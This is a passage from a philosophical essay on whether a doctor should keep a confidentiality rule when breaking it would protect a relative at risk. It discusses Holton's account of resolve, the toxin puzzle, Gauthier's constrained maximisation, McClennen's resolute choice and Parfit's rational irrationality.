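The questions about earnings are the closest these experiments come to testing reflection. Participants who had to work out what waiting would cost them were 12 percentage points less likely to wait. Attention may explain some of this difference, since people who skip the instructions can wait by mistake. But more than half of those who had just worked out the cost still waited.

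The doctor knows what her rule is for, whereas nobody told the participants why they should wait. They could suppose that the experimenters had some good reason, but they couldn't check whether waiting served it. The doctor can check her rule against its purpose, and in Kate's case she finds that keeping the rule defeats that purpose.

The other difference is that a participant who waited lost her own money, whereas the doctor's silence puts Kate at risk. People may admire the participant's sacrifice, or at least think it harmless. Gächter and colleagues did run one version of the task in which the decision affected others. They promised a dollar to the Red Cross and cancelled the gift if the participant jumped the light. This raised the share who waited from 55% to 61%. Adding a 10% chance of losing all one's earnings for jumping the light hardly changed this figure, and a 90% chance raised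 it to 78%. In each of these versions, the participant helped the charity by keeping the rule. To learn about cases like Kate's, experimenters would need to tell people what the rule was for and then cancel the gift if they waited.

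## Resolve: refusing to reopen the question

The doctor could settle the question of secrecy once, at a calm moment, and afterwards refuse to reopen it. When the unfaithful husband's wife sits crying in the surgery, the doctor would remember that she had already decided, and would keep quiet without asking whether telling her might be best. She could do this without forgetting what secrecy is for or coming to value it for its own sake.

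Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, explains why people need to treat decisions as settled. He thinks an intention is a separate state from belief and desire, much more like a plan. Someone who intends to catch the 8.15 train has stopped comparing it with the bus, so she can arrange the rest of her morning around the train and tell a friend when to meet her. People have limited time and reasoning ability, so they would achieve very little if they reopened each decision whenever they could.

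Plans come under pressure, though. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, quotes Bratman's example of a pianist who has dinner with a wine-loving friend before he performs each night. Every morning the pianist clearly prefers playing well to drinking, but at dinner he is inclined to have the wine, even though he still knows just as well that it will spoil his playing.

### Weakness of will and judgement shift

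Philosophers have usually equated weakness of will with *akrasia*, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, argues that it is instead a failure to stick to a resolution, an intention formed partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. A man who agrees with every argument for giving up meat but has never intended to give it up is inconsistent, but few people would call him weak-willed. They would call him that if he kept vowing to stop and kept giving in to rare steak.

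Giving up a resolution is weak only if doing so is unreasonable. Someone might resolve to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If she is desperately thirsty after one day, she should have a drink, and holding out would be stubborn.

Holton's definition covers a common kind of temptation that the traditional one misses, in which the tempted person changes her mind about what is best. Holton calls this judgement shift. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023) sets out Holton's explanation using an experiment in which children could ring a bell to get a sweet immediately. A child's attention fixes on the sweet, she feels a strong urge to ring, and she realises that she will probably give in. She is uncomfortable expecting to do something she thinks foolish, so she decides that having the sweet now is better after all. When she rings the bell she is following her own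 judgement, so she isn't akratic, but she has still given in.

The doctor is in the same position during the ten minutes when telling the wife seems plainly best. She can't resist by following her judgement, because she now judges that she should tell the wife.

### Reconsidering, revising and rehearsing

Holton thinks she can resist by not reconsidering. *Revising* a resolution means changing it, while *reconsidering* it means suspending it and being ready to change it if the reasons favor doing so. Under temptation, reconsidering tends to lead to revising, and Holton compares it to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water.

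Not thinking about the resolution at all would rarely work either. A smoker who has quit needs to notice whether she has picked up a cigarette, so she has to think about cigarettes. Holton says she should *rehearse* her resolution, reminding herself of it, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without suspending it.

Reconsidering takes several steps, and Holton argues that people can stop partway, even though a thought they try to suppress usually comes back. If someone asks you not to think of the number two, you will fail at once. If she asks you not to go through your route home from work in detail, you may picture the first street, but you can probably stop there. Similarly, the doctor can't help thinking that she could tell the wife, but she can decline to go on and consider how the wife would take it, whether the marriage would survive and what the husband deserves.

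Even rehearsing the reasons for a rule can be risky. Holton cites a finding by the psychologists Karniol and Miller that people who concentrate on the benefits of holding out are more likely to give in, unless those benefits are much larger than the benefits of yielding. Temptation makes the benefits of holding out look smaller, so thinking about them doesn't help. The doctor would do better to tell herself "I don't discuss patients" than to go over the case for secrecy while the wife is crying.

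### Why refusing to reconsider can be rational

Holton describes a young, healthy smoker who enjoys her early morning cigarette and has good reason to give up smoking soon. Smoking this morning is reasonable if she has resolved to stop next week, but unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today. The cigarette would give her the same pleasure and do her the same harm in either case, so she seems to have made smoking unreasonable just by deciding not to do it.

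Bratman calls this *bootstrapping* and thinks it unacceptable. If deciding to do something were itself a reason to do it, people could create reasons for any foolish act by deciding on it. But if the smoker's resolution gives her no reason to refuse a cigarette, and this morning she sincerely judges that one more would be best, it is hard to see how refusing could be rational.

Holton's answer depends on the difference between reconsidering a resolution and revising it. He argues that when the desires a resolution was meant to defeat prompt a person to reconsider it, the resolution gives her a reason not to, and that this reason is nearly always decisive. If she does reconsider, her having made the resolution is only one consideration among many. It may count for something, since breaking a resolution can weaken her willpower or her confidence in it, but it may well not be enough to justify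 keeping the resolution.

A smoker who never reopens the question of whether to smoke keeps her resolution without acting against any conclusion, because she hasn't reached one. If she reopens it, concludes that she should smoke and then refuses the cigarette, she acts against her own judgement. Holton imagines a perverse god who punishes every correct long division. People could train themselves to get their sums wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid long division whenever possible, which would be inconvenient but rational. Reopening a question every time but always deciding in favour of the resolution is like getting the sums wrong, while leaving the question closed is like avoiding them.

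Leaving the question closed has a practical justification. People who can do this achieve more of their long-term aims, so the disposition is worth having, and acting on it is rational. The refusal to reconsider has to be a habit, because anyone who stops to ask whether to reconsider is already reconsidering.

Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, quote the conditions that Holton later proposed for such habits. It is rational to tend not to reconsider when facing the very temptation the resolution was meant to overcome, or when one's judgement would be worse than when one made the resolution. It is rational to tend to reconsider if the reasons for the resolution no longer hold, if circumstances are importantly different from what one expected, or if one made an important mistake in forming it.

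Cohen and Handfield object that both tendencies can apply at once. A frightened patient outside an operating theatre is a worse judge than she was at home, which favours not reconsidering. But she has also learned that she fears pain more than she realised, which favours reconsidering. Whether she goes in or leaves, she acts on a useful tendency, so on Holton's account she can hardly go wrong. Holton could specify more exactly when each tendency is useful, but if he took this far enough, his conditions would amount to saying that people should do whatever benefits them. Cohen and Handfield compare this to David Lyons's argument that rule utilitarianism turns back into act utilitarianism.

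Holton accepts that the conditions conflict and thinks people have to learn from experience which tendency to trust. He adds that those prone to self-deception should be slower to reconsider. The conditions also conflict when the wife cries, because the doctor is judging under pressure but has also learned how unhappy the wife is. If the doctor knows she has regretted decisions made in front of distressed people, she has good reason to leave the question closed.

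### The evidence on willpower

Holton takes some of his evidence from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who offered young children one cookie if they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see either reward found it much harder to wait. Those who managed it sometimes reminded themselves what they were waiting for, but mostly they distracted themselves by singing, covering their eyes or inventing games. One of the best at waiting took a nap. These tactics fit the advice to rehearse briefly and not reconsider, though the child who napped wasn't making any effort to resist while asleep.

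Holton also cites research on *ego depletion*, the idea that willpower tires like a muscle. In one experiment, people who had to eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on puzzles. In another, people who suppressed their emotions during a film squeezed a handgrip for less time afterwards. People who had practised self-control for a while, for example by improving their posture, seemed to tire less. Holton concludes that willpower is a faculty distinct from a person's desires and intentions, because exercising it in one task affected performance in different ones.

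Later research has not supported the depletion effect. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues tested it in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, and found an average effect close to zero. In 2021 Vohs and colleagues used different tasks in 36 laboratories, with about 3,500 participants, and again found little or no effect. Mischel's work has held up better, but Watts, Duncan and Quan reported in 2018 that children's ability to wait predicted their later achievement much more weakly than earlier studies had suggested, especially after controlling for family background.

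These results weaken the case for a separate faculty of willpower. They affect the claim that people resist temptation by not reconsidering less, because Holton didn't base that claim on the depletion experiments and acknowledged in a footnote that they gave no evidence for it. But his practical justification depends on people with this disposition doing better in life, and the evidence for that is now weaker than he thought.

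### Whether temptation reaches the intention not to reconsider

In his 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions. The doctor intends to keep the husband's secret, and she also intends not to reconsider this. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that the added intention is no protection, because whatever tempts the doctor to tell also tempts her to reconsider. In the doctor's case, the argument goes like this:

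1. Temptation makes it seem to the doctor that she has a reason to tell the wife.
2. She can't deliberately tell without intending to, so she also seems to have a reason to intend to tell.
3. It would be inconsistent to intend both to tell and to keep the secret, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention to keep it.
4. The only rational way to give up an intention is to reconsider it, so she seems to have a reason to do that.
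5. She intends not to reconsider, and it would be irrational to do so while she still has this intention. She therefore seems to have a reason to give up the intention not to reconsider as well.

Liberman assumes that a reason to pursue an end is an equally strong reason to take the only rational means to it, so the pressure is as strong at the last step as at the start. Suppose the doctor can withstand 20 units of pressure on any one intention, and the wife's tears exert 30. Then both the original intention and the intention not to reconsider it will give way. Adding a third intention, not to reconsider the second, would not help.

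Liberman suggests replacing the extra intention with a desire, so that the doctor intends to keep the secret and *wants* not to reconsider. People often act against their desires without being irrational, as when someone who would like to be at the beach goes to work. The doctor could therefore reconsider without first giving up her desire not to, so the argument fails at the last step and the desire can keep discouraging her from reconsidering. Liberman thinks such a desire can survive temptation because it has a separate basis in the doctor's desire to be someone who carries out her plans.

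Bruxvoort doubts that the desire to be effective is any safer. Temptation makes some reasons much more noticeable than others, and this desire may not count for much at that moment. Being effective also doesn't require keeping every resolution. An athlete who follows her training plan too rigidly may injure herself, so a tempted person can tell herself that one lapse won't make her ineffective. Bruxvoort recommends developing a character that is less open to temptation. Someone who enjoys running is more likely to finish a marathon than someone who entered on a dare.

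Liberman's argument is convincing about what the doctor will find if she examines her reasons. It is weaker against the view that she should habitually avoid examining them, since a habit can take effect before she asks what supports it. Liberman allows that people sometimes resist in other ways and claims only that the extra intention is unreliable. If so, the doctor's protection comes mainly from practice. Bruxvoort's advice would also help with the crying wife, but a doctor who trained herself to find all disclosure distasteful would find it distasteful to warn Kate too.

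Schwenkler describes a temptation that refusing to reconsider could not block. In his example, he decides to finish a section of a paper before his class at noon. He answers a few emails, gets coffee, reads part of a relevant book and reformats his bibliography, and by noon he has written almost nothing. He never goes back on his decision. Each activity seems compatible with it, because "finish the section" doesn't specify what he has to do at any given moment.

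The doctor could break her rule this way. Though firmly resolved to keep the husband's secret, she wants to comfort his wife and says, "Whatever it was, I'm sure it's over now." She thinks of this as kindness, not disclosure, but the wife now knows that there was something. A precise rule such as "say nothing at all about another patient" leaves less room for such mistakes. But Schwenkler argues that people can't make all their decisions so precise, and that resisting this kind of temptation takes practical wisdom.

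### Whether a resolution is itself a reason

Some philosophers accept a claim that Holton tried to avoid, that resolving to do something gives a person a reason to do it. Adam Bales and Toby Handfield gave this answer in the title of their 2021 *Synthese* article, "Resolutions provide reasons or: 'how the Cookie Monster quit cookies'". The Cookie Monster, a puppet from the children's programme *Sesame Street*, famously cannot resist a cookie. The puzzle is hardest for someone like him. When the plate arrives, he wants the cookie and judges that he should eat it, so any reason he still has to refuse must be one that his changed judgement leaves out. His resolution could be that reason.

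Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, defends a view of this kind by comparing resolutions with promises. A promise to collect a friend from the airport lets her plan her day around it, and a resolution to watch only one episode of a TV series similarly lets a person plan to write afterwards. Sun argues that the leading explanations of why promises give reasons apply to resolutions too. For example, if breaking a promise is wrong because the promiser carelessly created an expectation in someone else, a person who breaks a resolution has carelessly created one in herself.

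On this view, a gambler who returns to the table after resolving to stop is making a mistake at that moment, even if he now thinks he ought to play and even if one evening's gambling would not ruin him. His resolution is a reason not to play, and he has given it too little weight. Sun adds that people can remember a resolution after their original reasons for it have lost their appeal. A tired woman doing yoga at six in the morning may have no better reason to give than that she told herself she would.

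The obvious objection is bootstrapping. The philosopher John Broome asks how anyone could "create a reason for yourself out of nothing". Sun replies that promises create reasons and nobody accuses them of bootstrapping, and she applies the comparison to three kinds of case:

- *Circumstances change.* If the friend's flight is cancelled, the promise to meet her lapses. A resolution can lapse in the same way.
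- *The resolution is to do something immoral.* Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to do wrong gives any reason at all. Sun thinks that either answer would avoid the problem for resolutions.
- *The person already had more reason to do something else.* Someone who resolves to watch television, knowing that she ought to be working, does gain a reason to watch. But it is a weak one, because her resolution doesn't represent what she really stands for, and it won't outweigh her reasons to work.

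The comparison is weakest where a promise depends on another person. A friend can hold you to your promise or release you from it. Liberman notes that some philosophers doubt that anyone can be bound by a promise to herself, because she could release herself whenever she liked. The tempted doctor would want to do so.

The doctor also faces a difficulty because she counts only results. If she treats her resolution as Smart treated his desert-island promise, breaking it matters only because of the damage to her disposition, *d*, which she has already included. If Sun persuades her that the resolution counts for more, she will no longer be keeping the rule only for its results.

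### Disagreeing with oneself

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* offers an explanation that suits the doctor better. On this account, a person whose judgement has shifted can rationally stay resolute by attending to her disagreement with her earlier judgement. If a sensible colleague had looked at the same facts and reached the opposite conclusion, the doctor would have reason to doubt her own. She was sensible that morning too, so her earlier conclusion gives her a similar reason for doubt. The disagreement may therefore undermine her new judgement, and if it does, acting on that judgement can be irrational.

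The doctor can accept this without valuing resolutions for their own sake. It gives her evidence about which of two judgements is more likely to be right, which she needs even if she cares only about results. It also works after she has started to reconsider, when it is too late to follow Holton's advice. She may have almost persuaded herself to tell the wife when she remembers that she thought the opposite at breakfast, and that only the wife's crying is new since then.

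Resolve helps much less with a mistaken exception. If the doctor consistently overestimates how much good a disclosure would do, she will make the same error before and after the decision, so no conflict between her judgments will warn her. Refusing to reconsider would protect her, because she would never make the calculation. But Holton's conditions favour reconsidering when circumstances differ importantly from what one expected, and a doctor who is calm but mistaken will believe that they do.

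### When she has already answered the question

In Kate's case the doctor has already reconsidered and reached the right answer. She can refuse to go over it again, but she would then be keeping her resolution despite her own conclusion that silence would be worse. Holton doesn't defend this. He says a person should reconsider an agreement if something far more important comes up, or if she realises how wrong it would be to comply.

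The doctor could have stopped reasoning earlier. When Steve told her his diagnosis, she couldn't help seeing that Kate was at risk, but she could have declined to take the further steps needed to weigh that risk against the damage to trust. She would then not have known that telling was better, so Kate's case would not have been a true exception as defined here, but Kate would still have gone without screening. Holton's conditions don't favour stopping either, because the doctor was calm and was facing facts she hadn't anticipated, not a desire that her resolution was meant to defeat.

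In his review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet identifies a difference that explains why the crying wife and Kate call for different treatment. Someone who makes an ordinary resolution believes that changing her mind later would be a mistake, so it is rational for her to hope that she won't reconsider. On her quiet Sunday, the doctor would have said that changing her mind and telling the wife would be a mistake. If she had heard Kate's case in full, she would have said that telling was right. A single habit may cover both cases, and she may be wise to have it, but in Kate's case it has already failed to stop her from thinking.

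According to Cohen and Handfield, Bratman generally judges whether it is rational to keep an intention by whether the habits behind it are useful. But he allows that if it is obvious to a reflective person that she should reconsider, she may rationally do so, even if this breaks a useful habit. Cohen and Handfield think this only partly answers the objection they call "trait-worship", which is Smart's charge of rule worship applied to habits. His exception covers the obvious cases, but not those where keeping the intention does harm that is harder to see.

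Sun doesn't extend her account to true exceptions either, because she thinks stronger reasons can outweigh a resolution. In her example, a person should give up an evening's writing to watch television with a friend who has just been through a breakup. Kate's risk of cancer is a much stronger reason than a friend's need for company.

Cohen and Handfield come closest to defending resolve even when it does harm. They suggest that people need it to be agents at all, whether or not it benefits them on a given occasion. Someone who questioned every ground for acting, like the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, would never finish anything. They offer this only as a plausible sketch. Even if they are right, their argument gives the doctor no reason to stay silent, because a person can have a firm habit of ending deliberation and still act on the conclusion she has reached. She may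 need resolve to telephone Kate, since silence is easier. If the line is busy on Monday, she may have persuaded herself by Thursday that silence was best.

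## Whether a rational plan makes the later act rational

Resolve helps the doctor only while she doesn't reconsider whether to tell. According to a stronger claim, she has a reason to stay silent even after she has reconsidered and seen that telling Kate would do more good. On this view, if it is rational to adopt a plan or disposition, it is also rational to act on it and irrational to act against it. Since the doctor was right to resolve never to tell a secret, she would now be right to keep Steve's.

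The principle that a rational plan makes the later act rational usually makes no difference. A woman who plans to save for a house gets the house by saving, so her reasons for the plan are also her reasons for each deposit. To test the principle, philosophers needed a plan that people benefit from having but not from carrying out.

### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who puts a vial of toxin in front of a woman. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has that intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and she may then change her mind.

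If she plans at midnight to collect the million and then pour the toxin away, she doesn't intend to drink it. A million dollars would be worth a day's illness, which is perhaps a reason to drink, but by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking can't change that. She knows this tonight, so she expects not to drink, and therefore doesn't intend to.

The contract forbids her to hire a hypnotist or arrange to forget the facts. She also may not give herself a new incentive to drink, for instance by signing an agreement that gives her fortune to a political party she dislikes if she doesn't drink.

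Kavka explains her difficulty by saying that intentions are dispositions to act, which people base on their reasons for the act. She has a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. He concludes that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them, and that the same is true of beliefs.

The doctor may be in a similar position. Suppose Steve is a good judge of character, and he told her about his disease only because he could see that she meant to keep every secret. Her intention has already got him into treatment, and calling Kate now would not undo that.

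### The argument for drinking the toxin

David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational choice, thought that the woman should drink. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If she intends to drink and then drinks, she gets a million dollars and a day's illness. If she never intends to drink, she gets neither.
2. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still. But someone who expects to do that doesn't intend to drink, so she can't choose it as a plan.
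3. The best plan she can choose therefore includes drinking.
4. If reason told her to drop the plan tomorrow, she would foresee this tonight and be unable to adopt it. Reasoning well would then have lost her a million dollars.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. People reason about what to do in order to get what they want, and in this case a person who insists that each act must have the best results from then on will do worse than a person who doesn't.

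In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed that a person should go on with a plan as long as she expects to do better by completing it than she would have expected to do if she had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. Some plans that people had reason to adopt fail it. Suppose a man threatens his neighbour with a ruinously expensive lawsuit, reasonably expecting the neighbour to give way, but the neighbour ignores him. Suing would leave the man worse off than if he had never made the threat, so by this test he should not sue.

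A critic will object that the woman can't go back to a time before the plan. With the vial in front of her, she can have the million dollars with the illness or without it. Gauthier would say that if she thinks this way, she will never have the million. The critic can agree, and add that irrational people get the money because the billionaire is paying people to be irrational.

### Honesty among people who can half read each other

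Nobody scans brains at midnight, so the argument has practical importance only if people can detect each other's intentions in ordinary ways. Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that they can do so well enough. He considered two people who have agreed to cooperate, will never meet again and face no penalty for cheating. Each gets the following payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
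|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| She cheats | 1 | 1/3 |

Whatever the other person does, she gets 1/3 more by cheating. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to punish people who broke their agreements in situations like this, while Gauthier wanted to show that rational people would keep their agreements without one.

Gauthier distinguished two kinds of people. As Mintoff explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), a *straightforward maximiser* keeps an agreement if and only if keeping it has the greatest expected value for her. Two such people will both cheat and get 1/3 each. A *constrained maximiser* keeps an agreement if, given how likely she thinks the others are to keep it, she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated. She will cheat someone she recognises as a cheat. In *Morals by Convention*, Gauthier regards her as equally rational but says that she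 "reasons in a different way".

If everyone could see everyone else's character, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and nobody would exploit them. If nobody could see anything, straightforward maximisers would exploit them constantly. Gauthier assumed something in between, which he called translucency. As Koons (1994) summarises the central claim, people are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximiser if she really is one. Let

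- *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population;
- *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and cooperate;
- *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who recognises her and exploits her.

Everyone can count on 1/3, the payoff when both cheat, except when one of these things happens. A constrained maximiser gains an extra 1/3 when she cooperates with another and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her. Her expected payoff is

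1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 whenever he exploits somebody, so his expected payoff is

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The first is larger if

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, their chance of cooperating when they meet each other (*p*) must be more than three times their chance of being exploited when they meet a cheat (*q*). With *p* at 80% and *q* at 20%, the ratio is 4, and constraint yields about 0.43 while cheating yields 0.40. If *q* rises to 40%, the ratio falls to 2, and constraint yields 0.40 while cheating yields about 0.47. The ratio must exceed 11 when only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, but only about 2.1 when nine in ten are, so constrained maximisers need less skill at spotting cheats when they are more common.

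On this view, Hume's sensible knave loses chances to cooperate even if nobody ever catches him, because people can partly see what he is like. But Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's calculation may suit only a single person entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. Franssen finds that if two people both choose their dispositions rationally, they will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

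Even if the calculation is right, it shows only that *becoming* a constrained maximiser can be advantageous. Suppose the other person has read her character correctly and has already done his part. She would now get 1 by cheating and 2/3 by keeping the agreement. Gauthier needs the principle about plans and dispositions to show that keeping the agreement is rational at this point, just as he needed it to show that the woman should drink.

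These agreements also differ from the doctor's silence in who bears the loss. A constrained maximiser gives up 1/3 herself, after gaining from her partner's trust. When the doctor keeps Steve's secret, the loss falls on Kate, who was never a party to the agreement.

### The myopic, the sophisticated and the resolute doctor

Edward McClennen defended a similar view about one person choosing at different times. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets it out with a small decision tree, and the crying wife provides a tree of the same shape. Suppose that the doctor sees at breakfast that the unfaithful husband's wife has booked an appointment for four o'clock. She has up to two choices to make:

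- *At breakfast*, she can refer the wife to a colleague, which she values at 6 points, or decide to see her.
- *At four o'clock*, if she sees her, she can keep the secret, which she now values at 10 points, or tell, which she now values at 0.

She knows from experience that when the wife starts to cry, she will prefer telling. What happens depends on how she plans:

| Way of choosing | At breakfast | At four o'clock | Points, as valued at breakfast |
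|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Decides to see her and keep the secret | Tells her | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would tell, and refers her | Does not see her | 6 |
| Resolute | Decides to see her and keep the secret | Keeps the secret | 10 |

McClennen traced the difference to three conditions that all seem reasonable. *Dynamic consistency* requires that an acceptable plan stay acceptable as the person carries it out. The myopic doctor violates this. *Normal and extensive form coincidence* requires a person to aim for the same outcome whether she settles everything in one choice or chooses several times. The sophisticated doctor violates this, because if she could bind herself at breakfast, she would see the wife and keep the secret. *Separability* requires a person to judge the options that remain at each point as if she were facing them for the first time. The resolute doctor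 violates this, because at four o'clock she keeps to a plan she would not adopt if she were starting afresh.

Someone whose preferences never shift can satisfy all three conditions. The doctor has to give one up, and because the resolute doctor ends up with the most points, McClennen would drop separability. Dropping it would affect other cases too, since Smart assumes separability when he says that the desert-island promise counts only through its future effects, and so does anyone who refuses to drink the toxin.

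The argument fits Kate's case less well. Verbeek points out in a note that dynamic consistency is plausible only if no unforeseen information arrives. If the doctor never imagined a patient like Steve when she made her resolution, she can drop it without being inconsistent in McClennen's sense. But if she foresaw such a patient and decided to keep the secret anyway because she expected to misjudge most exceptions, she can't treat Kate's danger as unforeseen.

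### Someone who ignores every threat

Derek Parfit rejected the principle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, and called such cases "rational irrationality". Chappell (2017) retells one of them in *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*. In a society of rational egoists, some people make themselves into threat-fulfillers, who visibly carry out their threats even when doing so harms them. One of them straps a bomb to his chest and threatens to blow up himself and his victim unless she obeys. She would rather obey than die, so he can threaten her safely, and more than once.

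Her best defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who visibly ignores all threats whatever the consequences. A threat-fulfiller then has no reason to threaten her, because he would only get himself killed. Suppose she would otherwise give in to 20 threats over her life and lose 10 points each time. Ignoring threats saves her 200 points. But there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody will misread her and threaten her anyway, and she would lose 10,000 points by dying, so this risk reduces her expected gain by 10 points. The expected gain is still 190 points, so she is right to change her character.

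Then a man misreads her and threatens her with a real bomb, which he will certainly set off if she ignores him. She would lose 10 points by giving in. Even if she then had to give in to 20 more threats later, she would lose only 210 points in total, while ignoring him would lose her 10,000. The principle implies that ignoring him is rational, because it was rational to become a threat-ignorer. Parfit agrees that becoming one was rational, but holds that ignoring this threat is still irrational.

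In Gauthier's weaker version of the principle, acting on a disposition is rational only if it is also rational to *keep* the disposition at the time. The woman can then rationally give in, because ignoring threats became a disastrous policy as soon as the man threatened her. But Chappell observes that a disposition doesn't protect her if she will drop it once it becomes disastrous. A threat-fulfiller who can read her character will know that she will drop the disposition if he threatens her, so he will threaten her. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist is vulnerable in the same way, because she keeps her dispositions only while they do good.

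The weaker version doesn't help with the toxin case either. By noon, the woman can gain nothing more from her intention, so she has no reason to keep it, and the principle no longer requires her to drink. Gauthier's comparison with never having adopted the plan avoids this problem because it also includes what she has already gained from the plan.

Parfit also argued against the weaker version with a case he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and may kill them all afterwards to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him visibly irrational for a while, so the robber can see that threats are pointless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Parfit adds that these acts are not needed to convince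 the robber. It was rational for the man to become irrational and to stay that way until the robber leaves, but burning the manuscripts is still irrational.

### Two ways for a disposition to do good

Chappell explains such cases by noting that a disposition can do good through the acts it leads to or in other ways, such as by deterring a robber. He calls a disposition *well-calibrated* if it is valuable because of the acts it tends to produce. The drugged man's irrationality is valuable but not well-calibrated. The same is true of the intention to drink the toxin, since the woman is paid if the scanner detects the intention, and drinking only makes her ill. Chappell suggests that the principle is most likely to be true if it is limited to well-calibrated dispositions.

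This version suits the pianist who resolves not to drink wine before a performance. His resolution is valuable because it gets him to stay sober. Secrecy is harder to classify. It is partly well-calibrated, because keeping secrets usually does more good than telling them, and partly valuable because patients speak freely to a doctor they can see is discreet.

Chappell has a doubt that applies directly to Kate even if secrecy counts as well-calibrated. A hostile person might acquire a disposition that makes her kinder to people she meets but less likely to help needy people far away. Her conduct would improve overall, but Chappell would presumably not want to say that her failures to help the distant poor had become rational. The doctor's disposition to keep secrets may likewise improve her conduct overall while predictably making it worse towards relatives at risk of a treatable disease.

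### Judging a way of choosing by its success

Gauthier defends his view on the grounds that constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones, and McClennen defends his on the grounds that resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones. These arguments should appeal to the doctor, since she also values her rule for its results.

Verbeek doubts that success can settle which way of choosing is rational. In the toxin puzzle, a resolute person gets the million partly because the billionaire believes her when she says she will drink the toxin. She benefits from *being* resolute, whether or not resolute people choose their acts well. Similarly, a citizen of Stalin's Russia might have been safer if he had sincerely believed everything the Communist Party claimed. His safety would have been a good reason to want those beliefs, but not evidence that they were true.

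Gauthier denied that belief and action are alike in this way. He argued that a person may recognise that a badly supported belief would make his life go better, but can't recognise, when he acts, that an act will make his life go better and still think it irrational. Verbeek replies that the success of an act should be compared with the truth of a belief, not with the belief's benefits, because belief aims at truth as action aims at success. Nobody can recognise that a claim is true while thinking it irrational to believe it. Verbeek concludes that belief and action are alike, and that a way of choosing can be rational even if it sometimes fails, just as a well-supported belief can be false. He does require the person to have good reason to expect success.

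This turns part of Gauthier's reasoning against him. If nobody can recognise that an act will make things go better and still think it irrational, the doctor can't think it irrational to telephone Kate. In a true exception, she knows when she picks up the telephone that calling will do more good than keeping silent.

Verbeek also thinks that the best way of choosing varies with the situation, even when the pattern of preferences looks the same. Someone who wants to try an addictive drug once and then stop should be sophisticated and leave it alone, because he has good reason to doubt that he could stop. Mark, a boy who finds girls disgusting, has noticed that slightly older boys become infatuated with them, and he considers enrolling in an all-male military school to protect himself. Verbeek thinks Mark should do nothing and let his preferences change, because his later self will understand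 something that he doesn't.

The crying wife makes the doctor's judgement worse for ten minutes, so the doctor has good reason to side with her earlier self. But learning about Kate improves the doctor's judgement, which makes her more like Mark. Being resolute works well at four o'clock, but that doesn't show that she should be resolute here.

### What the resolute doctor prefers at four o'clock

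McClennen also faces a dilemma about the moment of choice. At four o'clock, with the wife crying, the resolute doctor keeps the secret. Either the doctor now prefers to keep it, all things considered, or she still prefers to tell.

Perhaps her plan has changed her preference, and she would now rather do what she decided at breakfast than give in. If so, she does what she most prefers, as any ordinary chooser would. A sophisticated doctor who knew that her plans affected her this way would also have agreed to see the wife. Since the plan and the preference no longer conflict, the case gives no reason to give up separability.

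If she still prefers telling, she acts against her own preference, and McClennen has to explain why this is rational. He can't just say that resolute people do better in the long run, because Parfit could accept that about people who ignore threats and still call it irrational to ignore a threat when the bomb is real.

According to Verbeek, McClennen claims that resolute choice is superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree about what is best. In the earlier example, someone is offered 50 now or 100 later on five occasions, and she always prefers waiting every time to giving in every time. Her successive selves could therefore agree to wait, like people who agree to cooperate. But each self would still most prefer to take the 50 while the others wait, so she faces the same dilemma again when the time comes to choose.

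Keeping to a plan is least troubling when only a craving has changed, not a judgement. If a doctor longs to comfort the wife but still thinks she should say nothing, no special theory of plans is needed to explain why keeping quiet is rational. If the doctor's judgement has changed too, Holton advises not reopening the question, which avoids the conflict without resolving it.

### Looking back when the plan is over

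Michael Bratman wanted to explain how it can be rational to keep to a plan in spite of a present preference, without having to accept that it is rational to drink the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he proposed what he called a no-regret condition. The person considers how she will look back on her choice once the plan is over:

- If she keeps to the plan, will she be glad that she did?
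- If she abandons it, will she wish that she had kept to it?

If both answers are yes, this can make it rational to keep to the plan even though she would now rather not.

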